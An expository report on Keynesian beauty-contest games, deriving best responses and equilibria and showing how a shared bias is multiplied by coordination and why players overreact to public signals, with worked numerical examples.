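# Beauty-contest games with average-action payoffs: shared bias, public signals and welfare

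## The game and its terms

A beauty-contest game is a model in which each person wants to act in a way that suits an uncertain state of the world and stays close to the average action of everyone else. Economists apply it to investment, price setting and trading in financial markets. A common illustration is an investor deciding how much to put into a new industry. She has to forecast the industry's productivity, which nobody can observe in advance, and how much other people will invest, because her return depends on both. Other people's investment matters to her because each firm does better in a larger industry.

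Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, put this investor's problem into a form that takes a few lines to solve. Write θ for the productivity of the industry, the *fundamental*, and ā for the *average action*, the mean investment of all players. Each unit of investment earns (1 − r)θ + rā. The weight r is the *coordination motive*; it lies between 0 and 1, and in this investment model Angeletos and Pavan keep it below one half. An investment of size a costs a²/2, so the last unit costs a. The investor goes on until that cost equals the return she expects:

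a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā)

E stands for her expectation, given what she knows. The formula gives her *best response*, the action that is best for her given her forecasts of θ and ā.

The game's name predates its formula and comes from a comparison in Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). To explain why professional investors put much more effort into predicting the market than into predicting what a company will earn, Keynes likened their work to a newspaper competition. Entrants pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes nearest to the average preferences of all the entrants. Someone who wants to win sets her own taste aside. She also can't just pick the faces that most people find prettiest, because the other entrants aren't choosing by their own taste either. She has to guess what average opinion expects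 average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third degree, and he believed that some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees".

In the newspaper competition, only the average choice matters. Keynes thought markets also involved a second activity. He called forecasting an asset's yield over its whole life "enterprise" and forecasting market psychology "speculation". The coordination motive, r, determines the balance between the two, with a weight of 1 − r on the fundamental.

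### The payoff and the best response

Most of the theory uses a payoff made of two penalties. A player who chooses a receives

u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā)²

The first penalty grows with the distance between her action and the fundamental, and the second with the distance between her action and the average action. Both distances are squared, so a distance of 2 carries four times the penalty of a distance of 1. Her highest possible payoff is zero, which she gets when a, θ and ā are equal. This payoff makes sense for any r between 0 and 1. The investment model does not allow that full range, because once r exceeds one half, average profit keeps rising as everyone invests more, and no level of investment is best for the group.

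The best response follows in four steps.

1. The player knows neither θ nor ā for certain, so she maximises her expected payoff. With very many players her own action has no noticeable effect on ā, and she treats the average as given.
2. A small increase in a changes her expected payoff at the rate −2(1 − r)(a − E(θ)) − 2r(a − E(ā)).
3. At the best action this rate is zero, so (1 − r)(a − E(θ)) + r(a − E(ā)) = 0.
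4. The two coefficients of a add up to 1, which leaves a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā).

The second derivative of the payoff is −2 everywhere, so this point is a maximum, and it gives the investor's formula again. Because the payoff is quadratic, her choice depends only on the expected values of θ and ā, not on how uncertain she is about either. Angeletos and Pavan suggest treating the quadratic form as an approximation to a wider class of payoffs.

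One of Keynes's examples fits the formula. He judged it unwise to pay 25 for an investment that the buyer believes is worth 30 but expects the market to price at 20 in three months. If 30 is the fundamental and 20 is the average opinion, a buyer with r = 0.75 arrives at 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 20 = 22.5 and declines to pay 25. She would accept that price if her coordination motive, r, were below one half.

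### Equilibrium when everyone knows θ

In an equilibrium every player's action is a best response to what the others do. Suppose that θ is common knowledge: all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. They then face the same formula and choose the same action, which must equal the average. Putting ā in place of a gives ā = (1 − r)θ + rā, hence (1 − r)ā = (1 − r)θ, and after division by 1 − r

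ā = θ

Every player chooses θ for any r below 1, so a strong wish to conform does not by itself move the group away from θ.

The coordination motive r determines how far players move from the fundamental θ when they expect the average action to differ from it. Subtracting θ from both sides of the best response gives a − θ = r(ā − θ), so each player's best action is r times as far from θ as the expected average. This report uses θ = 10 and r = 0.75 as a running example. If the players expected an average of 6, each would choose 7. If they foresaw that, they would choose 7.75, then about 8.31, and so on towards 10, closing a quarter of the remaining gap each round. With r = 0.2, the first round would already bring them to 9.2.

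At r = 1 the gap no longer shrinks. The fundamental drops out of the payoff, each player wants only to match the average, and every common action is an equilibrium. If all the others play 3, or 300, a player can do no better than play the same number. Keynes's competition is an example. Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren (2019) point out in *Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests* that any face can be the equilibrium choice there, even if all the entrants agree that another is prettier.

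When r is above 1, the gap grows from round to round. The algebra still gives ā = θ as the only solution, but Angeletos and Pavan show that this solution is unique only because players can choose any number. Suppose that r = 1.25, θ = 10 and actions must lie between 0 and 20. Everyone playing 10 is still an equilibrium. But if the others all play 20, the formula gives −0.25 × 10 + 1.25 × 20 = 22.5, so a player chooses the maximum of 20 too. If they all play 0, she also plays 0. The game now has three equilibria, and to forecast ā she would need to know which one the others have in mind, a problem that does not arise when r is below 1.

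The derivation also assumed so many players that no single action affects the average. Elzayn and Schutzman (2019), in *Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest*, solve the game for n players whose own actions count towards the average. A player who moves away from the others then moves ā part of the way with her, so she loses less by differing from them and gives their average action a weight below r. For r = 0.75, their formula gives a weight of about 0.43 with two players, 0.71 with ten and 0.746 with a hundred. The remaining weight goes to θ, so when θ is known everyone still plays θ at any n. If ā is instead the average of the *other* players' actions, as in Angeletos and Pavan's finite game, the weight is exactly r even with two players.

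### Guessing games and yes-or-no games

Many people know the beauty contest as a number-guessing game, which Nagel (1995) studied in the laboratory in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and a fixed prize goes to the player closest to p times the mean, where p might be two thirds. For any p below 1, the only equilibrium is that everyone names zero. If p is two thirds, the target cannot exceed 66.67, so nobody should name a higher number. Once everyone sees this, nobody should go above 44.44, and repeating the step eventually leaves only zero.

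This game has no fundamental. *Quantum Keynesian Beauty Contest with Continuous Variables*, a 2026 paper, replaces the prize with a penalty, so each player receives minus the squared distance between her number and p times the average. With many players, the best response is then pE(ā), which is the formula derived above with r = p and θ = 0. Mauersberger and colleagues discuss a variant that shows the effect of adding a fundamental. If the target is two thirds of the average plus 10, the equilibrium moves from 0 to 30, the only number equal to two thirds of itself plus 10. The running example has the same form, with 0.75 in place of two thirds and (1 − r)θ = 2.5 in place of 10, so its equilibrium is 10.

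A second neighbour is the coordination game in which players can only say yes or no. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, describe a crowd of players who each either invest or stay out. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of players who invest. Let everyone know that θ = 0.5. If all invest, each earns 0.5 and nobody wants to leave; if none invest, a lone investor would lose 0.5 and nobody wants to start. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the same is true for every θ between 0 and 1. (If each player instead sees θ with a little private noise, Morris and Shin show that a single equilibrium survives, in which players invest when their signal exceeds one half.)

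The difference comes from how a player responds to others' actions. In the yes-or-no game, a small change in l can switch her from staying out to investing, whereas a player who can choose any amount adjusts by only a fraction r of the change in ā. Low investment in the yes-or-no game may therefore mean that the group has settled in the worse of two equilibria. When actions are continuous and r is below 1, the only equilibrium is at θ, so an average action below θ must have another cause, such as a bias in the players' best responses or an error in their beliefs.

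### Signals and precision

Players seldom know θ. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) introduced the usual way to model this. Each player sees two noisy signals of θ. The *public signal*, such as a central bank's announcement, is y = θ + η. It is the same for everyone, and all players know that the others see it too. The *private signal* is x = θ + ε, where ε is drawn separately for each player and no one else observes it. The noise terms are normal with mean zero, independent of each other and of θ.

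*Precision* is one divided by the variance of a signal's noise, so a sharper signal has a higher precision. The public signal has precision α and each private signal has precision β. Before the signals arrive, players regard all values of θ as equally likely. Economists call this an improper uniform prior, because no true probability distribution spreads evenly over an unbounded line. Readers who dislike the device can use an equivalent that Elzayn and Schutzman offer, in which the players start out with a shared belief about θ, centred on y and with variance 1/α, and then each see one private signal. Either way, a player's forecast is the precision-weighted mean

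E(θ) = (αy + βx)/(α + β)

When both precisions equal 1, this is the midpoint of the two signals, so a player who sees y = 12 and x = 9 expects θ to be 10.5. Her action will differ from that forecast because she also has to predict ā, and the public signal is a better guide to others' actions than her private one. If players saw only y, they would all forecast y and play y, by the same algebra that gave θ before.

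An error in y shifts all players' actions together, so the average action varies around θ. This variation is called *volatility*. Errors in the private signals cancel in the average of a large group but spread the players' actions apart, and this spread is called *dispersion*.

The equilibrium remains unique when θ is uncertain, as long as r is below 1 and one technical condition holds. Substituting the others' best responses for ā in a player's best response, and repeating this k times, leaves a remainder of r^k times a forecast of forecasts of the average action. The remainder vanishes as k grows if these forecasts stay bounded. Angeletos and Pavan noticed that Morris and Shin had taken this condition for granted, and that limiting actions to a finite range guarantees it. More elaborate versions of the game remain in use. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* (2025), for instance,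 each player puts a different weight on each of the others' actions instead of responding to one common average, and the game still has a unique equilibrium in strategies that are linear in the signals.

We now introduce a constant m, the *shared bias*, into the running example. Every player's best response is then the one derived above minus m.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
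| θ | fundamental | 10 |
| r | coordination motive | 0.75 |
| α | precision of the public signal | 1 |
| β | precision of each private signal | 1 |
| m | shared bias | 0.2 |

### The planner

Economists judge how good an outcome is for the group by imagining a *planner*, who is not a player and who ranks outcomes, usually by the players' average payoff. The *first best* is the common action she would choose for everyone if she knew θ. With the payoff −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā)², the average payoff is −(1 − r)(ā − θ)² minus the variance of actions across players, so the first best is θ.

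In the standing example, the planner assigns −0.25 to the outcome where everybody plays 9 and −1 to the outcome where half the players choose 9 and half choose 11. The planner therefore prefers the first outcome, where everyone makes the same mistake, even though the average is exactly right in the second.

This ranking can change with the payoff even when behaviour does not. In Morris and Shin's 2002 game, the second penalty is relative: a player loses only to the extent that she is further from the others than players are on average, so one player's gain is another's loss. This adds r times the variance of actions to the payoff above. No single player can influence that variance, so her best response stays the same. Across the group, the relative penalties sum to zero, and the planner considers only squared distances from θ. Both outcomes then score −0.25, so the planner is indifferent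 between them.

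## How a constant bias lowers everyone's action

With the shared bias m, each player's best response is

a = (1 − r)E(θ) + rE(ā) − m

If θ and m are common knowledge, all players again choose the same action. Putting ā in place of a gives (1 − r)ā = (1 − r)θ − m, and after division by 1 − r

ā = θ − m/(1 − r)

In the running example, m/(1 − r) is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so everyone plays 9.2 instead of 10. Most of this shortfall comes from what players expect of each other. An unbiased player who expected an average of 9.2 would choose 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 9.2 = 9.4, which is 0.6 below the fundamental. Each player's own bias accounts for the remaining 0.2.

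### The multiplier

We can trace the extra 0.6 by supposing that all players first expect an average of 10 and then revise that expectation step by step.

| Round | Average that players expect | Their best response | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 9.65 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 9.65 | 9.5375 | 0.1125 |
| 4 | 9.5375 | about 9.453 | about 0.084 |

Each reduction is r times the one before, so the total shortfall is S = m + rm + r²m + r³m + … The terms after the first add up to rS, so S = m + rS, which gives S = m/(1 − r). The factor 1/(1 − r) is the *multiplier*, and it equals 4 when r = 0.75.

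The rounds are steps of reasoning, since all players move once, at the same time. A player reasons past the first round only if she expects the others to have the bias too. Someone who thought she alone was biased would expect an average of 10 and play 9.8. If every player thought this, the average would be 9.8 and the bias would not be multiplied.

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, found the same multiplier in a broader class of games, where payoffs need not be quadratic. They replace r with the slope of the best response, which is how much a player raises her action when all the others raise theirs by one unit. A small shock to one player's payoff changes the sum of all actions by 1/(1 − slope) times her own direct response. This factor exceeds 1 only if the slope is positive. In one of their applications, a group of people work on a shared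 product, and if one of them comes to dislike effort more, the others may cut their effort as well.

The formula also works for small groups. With four players and a slope of 0.75, a shock that lowers one player's best response by 0.2 lowers her action by 0.32 and each of the other three players' actions by 0.16, a total reduction of 0.8.

An upward constant has the same multiplier. In the guessing game with a target of two thirds of the average plus 10, the multiplier is 3, so the equilibrium is 30. Mauersberger and colleagues also report a version with one third in place of two thirds, where the multiplier is 1.5 and the equilibrium is 15.

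The result also holds when players see only noisy signals of θ. Suppose each player puts a weight w on the public signal y and 1 − w on her private signal x, then subtracts a constant s. Private errors cancel in the average, which is wy + (1 − w)θ − s. A player who responds to this average lowers her action by rs because the others have lowered theirs by s, and by a further m because of her own bias. In equilibrium her reduction must equal theirs, so s = rs + m, and s is again m/(1 − r). Angeletos and Pavan's general solution for quadratic payoffs has the same form. It is a weighted sum of the signals plus a constant, and that constant is the one in the best response divided by one minus the best response's slope. A shared bias therefore shifts the average action and leaves volatility, dispersion and the weights on the signals unchanged.

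### Three payoffs behind one best response

The formula with −m in it describes what players do, and players with quite different wishes can behave in this way.

They may aim at a target below the fundamental. Hagenbach and Koessler (2009), in *Strategic Communication Networks*, give the example of a firm whose divisions have to coordinate, while each division leans away from the action that suits the circumstances because of career concerns, effort aversion or the cost of adapting to local conditions. If the target lies b below θ, the payoff is

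u = −(1 − r)(a − θ + b)² − r(a − ā)²

and the best response is (1 − r)(θ − b) + rā. Compared with the unbiased one, it is lower by m = (1 − r)b. With r = 0.75, a bias of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a target 0.8 below θ.

Players may instead agree that θ is the right target but pay an extra private cost for each unit of action:

u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā)² − 2ma

The 2 in the last term cancels the 2 from differentiating the squares, so this term lowers the best response by exactly m. The investor in the previous section pays a²/2 to invest a, so her payoff needs no such factor. A fee of 0.2 per unit makes her invest 0.2 less at any given forecast.

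A wish to be a little below everyone else also produces the formula. A shop may want to charge slightly less than its competitors do on average, for instance. If the preferred distance below the average is d, then

u = −(1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − ā + d)²

The best response is (1 − r)θ + r(ā − d), so m = rd, and d is about 0.27 in the example. All players want to be d below the average, but in equilibrium they all end up at it. They stop at 9.2, where the pull back towards θ, 0.25 × 0.8, is as strong as the wish to undercut the others, 0.75 × 0.27. Ushchev and Zenou (2019), in *Social Norms in Networks*, study the opposite case, in which people want to exert more effort than their friends do on average. Most of them then exert more effort than would be best for the group.

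An observer who saw everyone play 9.2 could not tell which of these payoffs the players had. Any constant bias m has the same effect as a target m/(1 − r) below θ, and Angeletos and Pavan write all their best responses as a weighted average of the expected ā and an expected target. The target is the action everyone would choose if θ were known, here 9.2. The payoffs still matter for welfare because they determine whether the group loses when everyone plays 9.2 instead of 10.

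### What happens when players care more about coordination

The three payoffs lead to different predictions when r changes. The table holds b, the cost and d fixed at the values that produce a shortfall of 0.8 when r = 0.75.

| What players want | m | Shortfall below θ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target b = 0.8 below θ | (1 − r)b | b | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
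| To save a private cost, m = 0.2 | m | m/(1 − r) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| To be d ≈ 0.27 below the average | rd | rd/(1 − r) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

The multiplier is the same in every row, but the rows differ in how strongly a player reacts before she takes the others' reactions into account. With a low target, a higher r makes her care less about the target, and her direct reaction shrinks by the same factor as the multiplier grows. The group therefore ends up at θ − b for every r below 1. In this case, coordination adds nothing to the shortfall caused by the bias.

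A private cost also causes a shortfall without coordination, but coordination enlarges it. The wish to be below the average causes a shortfall only when r and d are both nonzero. If r = 0, players ignore the average, so they have no reason to undercut it. If d = 0, they have no wish to undercut it and, as the previous section showed, coordination alone produces no shortfall.

How much a private cost is amplified depends on what a rise in r is assumed to mean. In the payoffs above, the two weights add up to 1, so players who care more about the average care less about the fundamental. Ushchev and Zenou instead add a penalty for differing from others and leave the rest of the payoff unchanged. A player with productivity p who exerts effort a receives pa − a²/2, minus t/2 times the squared distance from her neighbours' average effort. Her best response puts a weight of t/(1 + t) on that average,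 so t = 3 corresponds to r = 0.75. A cost of 0.2 per unit of effort then lowers her best response by only 0.05, because the penalty discourages her from moving away from the average. The multiplier of 4 turns this into a group shortfall of 0.2, the same as if players did not care about the average.

Coordination therefore amplifies the effect of a private cost if it replaces concern for the fundamental, but leaves that effect unchanged if it is added to that concern. The effect of a shared bias also depends on how the bias is modelled. Hagenbach and Koessler treat effort aversion as part of a player's target, so a shared aversion lowers everyone's action one for one. Cooper and John treat it as a change in the payoff from effort, and in their example everyone's response magnifies the effect. Whether conformity makes a group's reluctance worse therefore depends on which description fits.

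Changes in the strength of interaction can help distinguish between payoffs. Ushchev and Zenou compare their game, in which players respond to the average of their neighbours' efforts, with one in which players respond to the *sum*. Stronger interaction always raises everyone's effort in the sum game, but in the average game it raises some players' effort and lowers that of others. A fall in effort as interaction grew stronger would therefore be evidence against the sum game.

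### Unequal biases

Let player i have her own bias mᵢ, and write m̄ for the mean bias in the group. Averaging everyone's best response gives the same equation as before with m̄ in place of m, so the average action is θ − m̄/(1 − r). Player i responds to this average and adds her own bias:

aᵢ = θ − mᵢ − r × m̄/(1 − r)

Suppose that half the players in the running example have a bias of 0.4 and the other half have none. The mean bias is still 0.2 and the average action is still 9.2. The biased players choose 9.0 and the unbiased ones choose 9.4. The unbiased players fall short of 10 by 0.6, three quarters of the group's average shortfall, because they want to stay near the others. To choose 10, a player would need an upward bias of 0.6.

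The biases affect the average action only through their mean. A tenth of the players with a bias of 2 lower it as much as the whole group with a bias of 0.2. If upward and downward biases cancel out, the average action is θ and each player's action differs from it by her own mᵢ. To work this out, the players must know m̄ but not who has which bias.

For low targets, where mᵢ = (1 − r)bᵢ, the formula says that player i falls short by (1 − r)bᵢ plus r times the mean of all the b's. Hagenbach and Koessler give the exact version for n players:

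([(n − 1) − (n − 2)r]bᵢ + r × the sum of the others' b's) / (n + r − 1)

As n grows, this approaches the formula for a large group. If all the b's are equal, it reduces to b at any n.

In one of their examples, four players have r = 0.5 and targets that lie 0, 3.8, 4.8 and 9 *above* the state. Their formula implies that the biases raise the players' actions by about 2.5, 4.1, 4.6 and 6.4. The player whose target equals the state raises her action by 2.5 to stay near the others, while the most biased player raises hers by 2.6 less than her bias of 9. The actions and the targets both average 4.4 above the state.

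*Targeting Interventions in Networks* (2017) also contains a beauty contest in which each person has her own target action. People coordinate only with their neighbours in a network, so the average action can depend on who is linked to whom. Ushchev and Zenou analyse this dependence when a player's best response puts weight 1 − r on her own target and r on the mean action of her neighbours. If all targets are equal, everyone plays the common target whatever the network. If targets differ, the average action still equals the mean target when all players have the same number of neighbours.

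This no longer holds in a star, where one player is linked to everyone else and the others are linked only to her. Take a star of three players with r = 0.75, and let one of them have a target 0.8 below θ. The mean bias is 0.27 wherever she is, but their solution gives an average shortfall of about 0.38 if she is at the centre and about 0.21 if she is at the edge. A bias at the centre lowers the average action more because both of the other players compare their actions only with hers.

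Players may also differ in how much they care about coordination. In an example from *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Bob and Carol coordinate with each other, while Ann follows Bob and nobody follows Ann. The paper's game has no bias, but we can add one by giving all three a constant of m = 0.2. If Bob and Carol each have a coordination motive of 0.75 and Ann has one of 0.5, Bob and Carol fall short of θ by 0.8, as in the running example. Ann falls short by 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A group made up only of people like her would fall short by 0.4, but she follows Bob, and his and Carol's stronger coordination motives multiply the bias more.

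### Biased players who can talk to each other

Players could not remove the shortfall caused by a shared bias just by sharing what they know, because the equilibrium is 9.2 even when everyone knows that θ is 10.

Communication matters more when biases differ. In Hagenbach and Koessler's game, each player has some information about the state and can send messages to any of the others before they all act. The messages don't directly affect payoffs. A player with a higher target than her listeners has a reason to exaggerate, because raising their actions lets her move closer to her own target without moving further from them. She tells the truth to a set of listeners only if her bias is close enough to the average bias of every subset of them. In the most informative equilibrium of the four-player example, the player with a bias of 4.8 informs everyone, the player with a bias of 3.8 informs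 only that player, and the players with the lowest and highest biases inform nobody. If all biases were equal, nobody would gain by lying, and the players could share all their information but would still choose θ − b.

A stronger coordination motive makes honesty easier in this game. Someone who lies to only some of her listeners moves their actions away from the other listeners' actions, which lowers her payoff more if she wants her action to be close to everyone's.

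*Who Says What* (Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to players who can send messages only to their neighbours in a network. Each player's action is again a weighted average of all the players' expected targets. When everyone knows the state, the weights are plain numbers that add up to 1, so a bias that all targets share shifts every action by the size of that bias. If everyone is linked to everyone else and all care equally about coordination, the bias in player i's action is her own bias plus the sum of all n biases, all divided by n + 1. With four players, this game corresponds to r = 0.75. If one of the four has a target 0.8 below the state, her action is 0.32 lower and the others' actions are 0.16 lower, as in the four-player case of Cooper and John. The results match because, at this r, a target 0.8 below the state and a private cost of 0.2 produce the same best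 response.

As the biases in such a fully linked group approach a common value, public messages about the state can become as precise as the players like. Bhowmik and colleagues show that in a star network, messages may stay coarse even when players have identical preferences. Equal biases therefore do not guarantee full honesty when some players cannot hear what others have said. The paper also lets players choose their biases, and choosing no bias can then be an equilibrium.

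### When players prefer to move against the average

The coordination motive can be negative. A firm deciding how much to produce, for instance, often gains by producing more when its competitors produce less. Economists call such actions *strategic substitutes*, and actions with a positive r *strategic complements*.

When r is negative, the multiplier 1/(1 − r) is below 1, and the group offsets part of its own bias. If r = −0.5 and m = 0.2, players lower their actions by 0.2 in the first round. In the second, they expect the others to be low and move back up by 0.1. They then move down by 0.05, and so on, until the shortfall settles at 0.2/1.5, or about 0.13. If half the players have a bias of 0.4 and the rest have none, the unbiased players end up slightly above the fundamental, at about 10.07, because they offset part of the others' shortfall. A low target is again an exception. The group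 still falls short by b, because m is then (1 − r)b, which is larger than b when r is negative.

In a small group with strategic substitutes, a player who receives a shock changes her action more than she would if the others kept theirs fixed. Cooper and John's formula shows why the total action nevertheless changes less. When she cuts back, the others expand, which leads her to cut back further, but their expansion is larger than her additional cut.

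The rounds settle down only if r is above −1. At r = −1 the shortfall alternates between 0.2 and 0, although the equation still has a solution at 0.1. Ushchev and Zenou find the same boundary when they allow people to enjoy being different from their neighbours. Their main results carry over as long as t, the taste for conformity, stays above −1/2, which corresponds to r = −1. A player with low productivity may then choose zero effort, the lowest the game allows, to be as different as possible from a productive neighbour.

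### When r is close to 1

As r approaches 1, the shortfall caused by a private cost grows without limit. A cost term of m = 0.2 lowers the average action by 2 when r = 0.9 and by 20 when r = 0.99. At r = 1 no equilibrium exists, because every player wants to be 0.2 below the average and they cannot all be below it. The same happens to players who want to be d below the average. If actions cannot be negative, θ = 10 and m = 0.2, everyone plays zero once r reaches 0.98, much as players in the basic guessing game reason their way down to zero.

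When the multiplier is large, players also need more rounds of reasoning to get close to equilibrium. When r = 0.75, three rounds produce a shortfall of 0.46, more than half of the final 0.8. When r = 0.9, three rounds produce a shortfall of 0.54, about a quarter of the final 2.0. Players who stop after a few rounds would produce nearly the same shortfall in both games, although the equilibrium shortfall is two and a half times as large in the second.

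When all players share a low target, the equilibrium stays at θ − b however close r comes to 1. If targets differ and r is just below 1, players choose almost the same action, and the network determines whose target counts most. In Ushchev and Zenou's game, a player's weight in this common action is proportional to her number of neighbours. Calvó-Armengol, de Martí and Prat (2011), in *Communication and Influence*, find a related result for people who each want to suit their own local circumstances and who give up some payoff to exchange information. As coordination comes to dominate, a person's influence on the others becomes approximately proportional to an index that gives more weight to being followed by influential people. Google's PageRank ranks web pages on the same principle.

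Above r = 1 the formula is misleading. For r = 1.25 and m = 0.2 it gives an average of 10.8, which implies that a downward bias raises everyone's action. But players who first expect an average of 10 would choose 9.8, then 9.55, and less each round after that. If actions must lie between 0 and 20, they end at zero, and 10.8 is an unstable equilibrium between the two extremes. Cooper and John exclude such cases by considering only stable equilibria, where the slope of the best response is below 1.

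## Why players overreact to public signals

Consider again the player who sees a public signal of 12 and a private signal of 9 and expects θ to be 10.5. In equilibrium, without a shared bias, she plays 11.4, because everyone else has also seen the 12 and she wants her action to be close to theirs.

### The equilibrium weights

Morris and Shin find the equilibrium by guessing its form and matching coefficients. The steps below leave out the shared bias.

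1. Suppose that every player puts weight w on the public signal and 1 − w on her private one, so that a = wy + (1 − w)x.
2. Private errors cancel in a large group, so the average action is ā = wy + (1 − w)θ.
3. A player knows y but not θ. She therefore expects the average to be wy + (1 − w)E(θ).
4. Her best response is (1 − r)E(θ) + r[wy + (1 − w)E(θ)], which simplifies to (1 − rw)E(θ) + rwy.
5. Her private signal enters only through E(θ), where it has weight β/(α + β). Its weight in her action is thus (1 − rw)β/(α + β), and in equilibrium this must equal 1 − w.

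Solving for w gives α/[α + β(1 − r)], so each player chooses

a = [αy + β(1 − r)x]/[α + β(1 − r)]

In the running example, players give the public signal a weight of 0.8. They would give it 0.5 if they were only forecasting θ, so the overreaction is 0.3. The table shows how the weight on the public signal depends on r and on the precision of private signals, with α = 1 throughout.

| Private precision β | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
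|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The first column shows the weight in a plain forecast. When r = 0.75, a public signal that is a quarter as precise as each private signal still gets half the weight.

Players overreact partly because other players do. If everyone else played their forecasts, which put a weight of 0.5 on y, a player's best response would put a weight of 0.6875 on it. If all players did that, the best response would rise to about 0.758, then 0.784, and eventually converge to 0.8. Each increase is r × β/(α + β), or 0.375, times the one before. These rounds therefore converge faster than the rounds that multiply a shared bias, where each increase is r times the one before.

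Myatt and Wallace (2008), in *On the Sources and Value of Information*, explain the weights by how much each kind of error lowers a player's payoff. An error in the public signal y moves her away from θ but not from the other players, who make the same error. It therefore affects only the first penalty in her payoff, which has weight 1 − r. An error in her private signal x moves her away from both θ and the others, so it affects both penalties. With r = 0.75, noise in the public signal lowers her payoff a quarter as much as equal noise in her private signal, so she gives the public signal four times the weight.

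*Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* shows that when players respond to particular people, a player's weight on the public signal rises with her own coordination motive, with those of the people she follows, and with those of the people they follow. Suppose again that Bob and Carol follow each other with r = 0.75 and that Ann follows Bob with r = 0.5. When both precisions are 1, Bob and Carol put 0.8 on the public signal and Ann puts 0.7 on it. Ann would put 0.67 on it if everyone in her group had r = 0.5.

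Overreaction also changes the mix of errors in the group. If all players in the running example played their forecasts, volatility and dispersion, measured as variances, would both be 0.25. With the equilibrium weights, volatility is 0.64 and dispersion is 0.04. Angeletos and Pavan prove that a higher r always raises volatility and lowers dispersion. Whether this makes the group worse off depends on the payoff.

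### A lone forecaster with a worse private signal

Huo and Pedroni (2020), in *A Single-Judge Solution to Beauty Contests*, point out that the equilibrium weights are the ones a person who cared only about θ would use if her private signal had precision (1 − r)β instead of β. A player in the running example thus weights her signals like a lone forecaster whose private signal has a precision of 0.25. Huo and Pedroni prove that the same discount works when θ changes over time and players receive a stream of signals, provided that the shocks are normal and the signals are linear in them. The discount applies only to errors that differ between players, not to errors they share.

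This equivalence makes it hard to detect coordination from average actions. A group with r = 0.75 and private precision 1 has an average action of 0.8y + 0.2θ, and so does a group with no coordination motive and private precision 0.25. Only the variance of individual actions differs, at 0.04 in the first group and 0.16 in the second.

Data on individuals help identify r only if the analyst knows something about the players' signals. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, show that without such knowledge any r below 1 can fit the observed means, variances and correlations of actions and the fundamental. A heavy response to public news therefore does not by itself show that people want their actions to be close to each other's, because they may just have poor private information.

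### Beliefs about beliefs

Morris and Shin also derive the weights from the chain of forecasts in Keynes's newspaper competition. Write Ē(θ) for the average forecast of θ, Ē²(θ) for the average forecast of that average, and so on. Replacing ā in the best response with the other players' best responses, again and again, gives

a = (1 − r)[E(θ) + rE(Ē(θ)) + r²E(Ē²(θ)) + …]

The player who sees y = 12 and x = 9 knows that the average forecast is 0.5y + 0.5θ, because private errors cancel. Her best guess of θ is 10.5, so she expects the average forecast to be 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10.5 = 11.25. She can work out the next terms in the same way.

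| What she forecasts | Her forecast | Its weight in her action |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 10.5 | 0.25 |
| The average forecast of θ | 11.25 | 0.1875 |
| The average forecast of the average forecast | 11.625 | about 0.141 |
| The same, one step further | about 11.81 | about 0.105 |

The whole series adds up to 11.4, the action that the equilibrium formula gives. In general, the k-th average forecast is

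Ēᵏ(θ) = (1 − μᵏ)y + μᵏθ, with μ = β/(α + β)

Each further round of averaging multiplies the weight on θ by μ, so the forecasts converge on the public signal y. A higher r shifts weight from the early forecasts to the later ones, which are closer to y.

A single person's forecasts do not drift in this way because of the *law of iterated expectations*: her best forecast of what she will believe tomorrow is what she believes today, since otherwise she would already have a reason to change her mind. The law fails for the average forecast because players have different information. The player who saw 9 expects the others' private signals to average 10.5, not 9, so she expects their forecasts to be closer to 12 than hers is. If the law held for averages, every forecast in the table would be 10.5 and she would play 10.5.

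Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, describe the same process as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The two states are θ and y. In each round of averaging, the system moves from θ to y with probability α/(α + β), and once at y it stays there. The weight on θ after k rounds is the probability that the system is still at θ.

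The convergence does not depend on normally distributed signals. Allen and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Dov Samet that whenever people start from the same prior beliefs, repeated averaging leads to the forecast that someone with only the public information would make. But with some non-normal distributions, the average forecast of the average forecast can be further from the public forecast than the average forecast is.

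Overreaction does not require a mistake. The player in the example uses both signals correctly, and her estimate of θ is 10.5. Her action of 11.4 is an overreaction only relative to that estimate. Her payoff also depends on ā, which she expects to be 11.7, so playing 10.5 instead would lower her expected payoff by 0.81, the square of the difference between the two actions. Morris and Shin stress that their result needs no wishful thinking or irrationality. They also mention Michael Chwe's findings that advertising costs more per viewer when the audience is large, and that products with a social side are more likely to be advertised this way. Buyers of those products benefit from knowing that other people have seen the advertisement too.

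Very long chains of belief matter little. When r = 0.75, the first ten terms of the series carry about 94 per cent of the weight. Huo and Pedroni note that in games of this kind, beliefs of sufficiently high order have a vanishing effect on the outcome, so predictions do not depend on layers of belief that nobody could observe.

### Ruling out other equilibria

Matching coefficients finds the only linear equilibrium but cannot rule out nonlinear ones. The infinite series rules them out only if its remainder goes to zero, which Morris and Shin's proof does not establish. Angeletos and Pavan close this gap by restricting actions to a finite range.

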